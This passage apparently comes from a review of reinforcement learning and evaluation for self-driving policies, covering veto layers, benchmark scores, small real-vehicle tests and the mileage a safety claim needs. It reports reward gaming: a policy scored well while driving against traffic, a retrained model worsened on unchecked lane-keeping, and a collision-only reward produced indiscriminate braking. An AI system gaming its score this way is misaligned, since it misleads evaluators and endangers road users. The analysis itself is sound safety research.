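NoRD improved in both tests and on most other measures of its driving, so reinforcement learning on a rule-based score doesn't always have these side effects. NoRD was the weakest of the four policies before this training, which left it more room for genuine improvement.

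### Vetoing plans in the car

A rule can also act after training, by rejecting a plan before the car follows it. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a layer that adjusts a policy's plan and tests whether the car's outline would overlap anything along the way. On 220 simulated routes with the VAD planner, the whole layer reduced collisions from 117 to 97, or from 8.2 to 5.6 per kilometre driven, and raised the driving score by 13.6 points.

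The layer also penalizes plans that get too close to other road users, but the planner can trade this penalty against progress. The penalty was a poor substitute for the overlap test, which the planner can't trade away. When the researchers removed the test and kept the penalty, collisions on the first 36 routes rose from 10 to 17, although the car drove almost the same distance.

The 97 remaining collisions show the limits of a veto, which depends on predicting where other road users will go and having a better plan to switch to. Stopping isn't always better, for example on a level crossing or in front of a lorry.

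Developers should also record how often the veto acts, to detect whether the policy is getting worse. If the veto blocks most of the policy's bad plans during testing, the collision count can stay low despite the decline, until the car meets a situation that the veto doesn't recognise.

### Sensible exceptions and missing rules

Strict rules can reject good driving. DriveCritic found that many sensible human drives received low rule-based scores. EPDMS deals with some of these cases by waiving a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, such as by briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle.

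This waiver works only where a recording of a human exists, so it can't help a car on the road. It also excuses a policy's violation when the human was careless. And it makes published scores harder to compare, because NAVSIM corrected its implementation after some papers had used the earlier version. *DriveFuture* (2026) gives scores from the two versions different names.

Dangers that nobody wrote a rule for are a more serious problem. PDMS, for example, doesn't count the direction of travel. *When the Score Becomes the Target* shifted 42 plans sideways so that the car drove an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, while its speed and its results on the other checks stayed practically the same. The average score changed by 0.00002.

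Training can worsen driving behavior that a score doesn't check. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller ReCogDrive model's PDMS from 0.86 to 0.91, but lowered its driving-direction score from 0.98 to 0.97 and its lane-keeping score from 0.86 to 0.80. EPDMS adds both checks, but a longer list of rules will still have gaps.

A rule that penalizes only collisions can also reward needless braking. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained policies for scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle. They paired each scene with one that had the same vehicle but no pedestrian. After training on both kinds of scene, ReCogDrive avoided a collision in 77% of the test scenes, up from 39%. When the researchers left out the scenes without pedestrians, the collision-free rate reached 94%, but only because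 the policy braked indiscriminately.

Ren and colleagues compared their takeover-based training with optimisation towards predefined collision-avoidance goals. The predefined goals worked slightly better with oncoming traffic, whose movements are fairly predictable, but brought limited improvement in other situations. Human corrections were more useful when the right response depended on details that the goals didn't cover.

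### What a higher benchmark score proves

Most of the gains in this field were measured on NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests a single 4-second plan. In the first version, other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. In the second, other vehicles respond to the car using a simple car-following rule, while pedestrians still follow their recorded paths. The second version also tests whether the policy can recover from small errors by giving it artificial camera views from positions near the end of its first plan.

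These changes made the benchmark somewhat more realistic. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues compared its scores with closed-loop simulation scores for 83 planners, using a reduced form of EPDMS. The two-stage test explained about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, versus 70% for the best single-stage test.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published PDMS results with Bench2Drive's closed-loop driving score for eight methods. The rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.90. For the collision check alone, the correlation was only 0.45. SafeDrive had the best results for collisions, road keeping and time to collision, but ranked fifth of the eight methods in closed-loop driving.

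The collision check may still predict collisions. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, so there was little difference to rank them by, and Bench2Drive also penalises slow driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's result to excessive caution. They add that tests on recorded traffic overrate both aggressive and overcautious driving, because other drivers don't swerve when the car cuts in too closely and the car never gets stuck waiting for a large gap.

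The scores have also bunched together. Of the 15 policies in the survey by Yang and colleagues that build on a large pretrained model and report a PDMS, 14 score between 89.1 and 91.7. Differences within that range indicate little about closed-loop driving. The EvaDrive policy has the highest PDMS in the survey, 94.9, slightly above the 94.8 for recorded human driving. Yet it completed only 40% of Bench2Drive's routes successfully, while AutoVLA, with a PDMS of 89.1, completed 58%.

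Even a perfect result on NAVSIM would be weak evidence of safety. The main test set has about 12,000 samples, or at most 13 hours of driving. If a policy has no failures in $n$ independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence). For 12,000 samples, that upper limit is one collision in 4,000 plans, or about one every four and a half hours of driving. The real uncertainty is greater because the samples come from only 136 longer scenes and so aren't independent.

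### Tests of tuned policies on real vehicles

Few researchers have tested policies on a real vehicle after this kind of refinement. Yang and colleagues list road tests for a method called HDP and vehicle tests for DriveAnchor and RAD-2, but the vehicles, sensors, situations and measures differ too much for the results to be comparable. Academic groups seldom have a suitable car, a safety driver and a permit. Carmakers do, but *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) also uses closed-loop simulation to measure how much reinforcement learning reduced its policy's collision rate.

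Luo and colleagues put ReCogDrive in a full-size car and repeated the hidden-pedestrian situation. The original policy got through safely in 1 of 5 attempts and the tuned one in 4 of 5, without further training on real driving. The result is encouraging because all the hidden-pedestrian events in the tuning data came from reconstructed scenes, and the real recordings in that data showed only ordinary driving. But if both versions were equally safe, a difference at least this large would still occur about 21% of the time. Four successes in five are also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 66%.

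The policy improved mainly by slowing down before it reached the vehicle that hid the pedestrian. Its braking after the pedestrian appeared was still weak in simulation, so it might do badly when a pedestrian steps out with no earlier cue to slow down. A rule-based program supplied the correct driving for training, which used no human preferences.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

Deaths are so rare that test drives can hardly measure them. Suppose human drivers are involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US average. If an automated car has the same rate $\lambda$, the probability that it drives $n$ miles without a death is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than this, a developer needs enough miles to bring that probability down to 5%:

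$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} = \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need five years, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars have at most half the human death rate would take 550 million miles without a death.

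Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by 2026, so a large fleet can approach these figures. With no deaths, 200 million miles would give 89% confidence. But the calculation assumes a single policy, and a fleet's software changes many times over such a distance. A new round of preference training can alter the policy in a day, after which the old version's miles are only indirect evidence about the new one.

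Developers can measure more common events instead. If an event happens to human drivers once every million miles, developers need only about 3 million miles without one to reach the same confidence. However, minor and fatal crashes don't always decrease together. A policy that learns to avoid scrapes in car parks could halve its total crashes and still be just as dangerous at 70 miles an hour. Developers can use simulation to repeat a high-speed hazard thousands of times after every update, but only if they have anticipated the hazard and included it.
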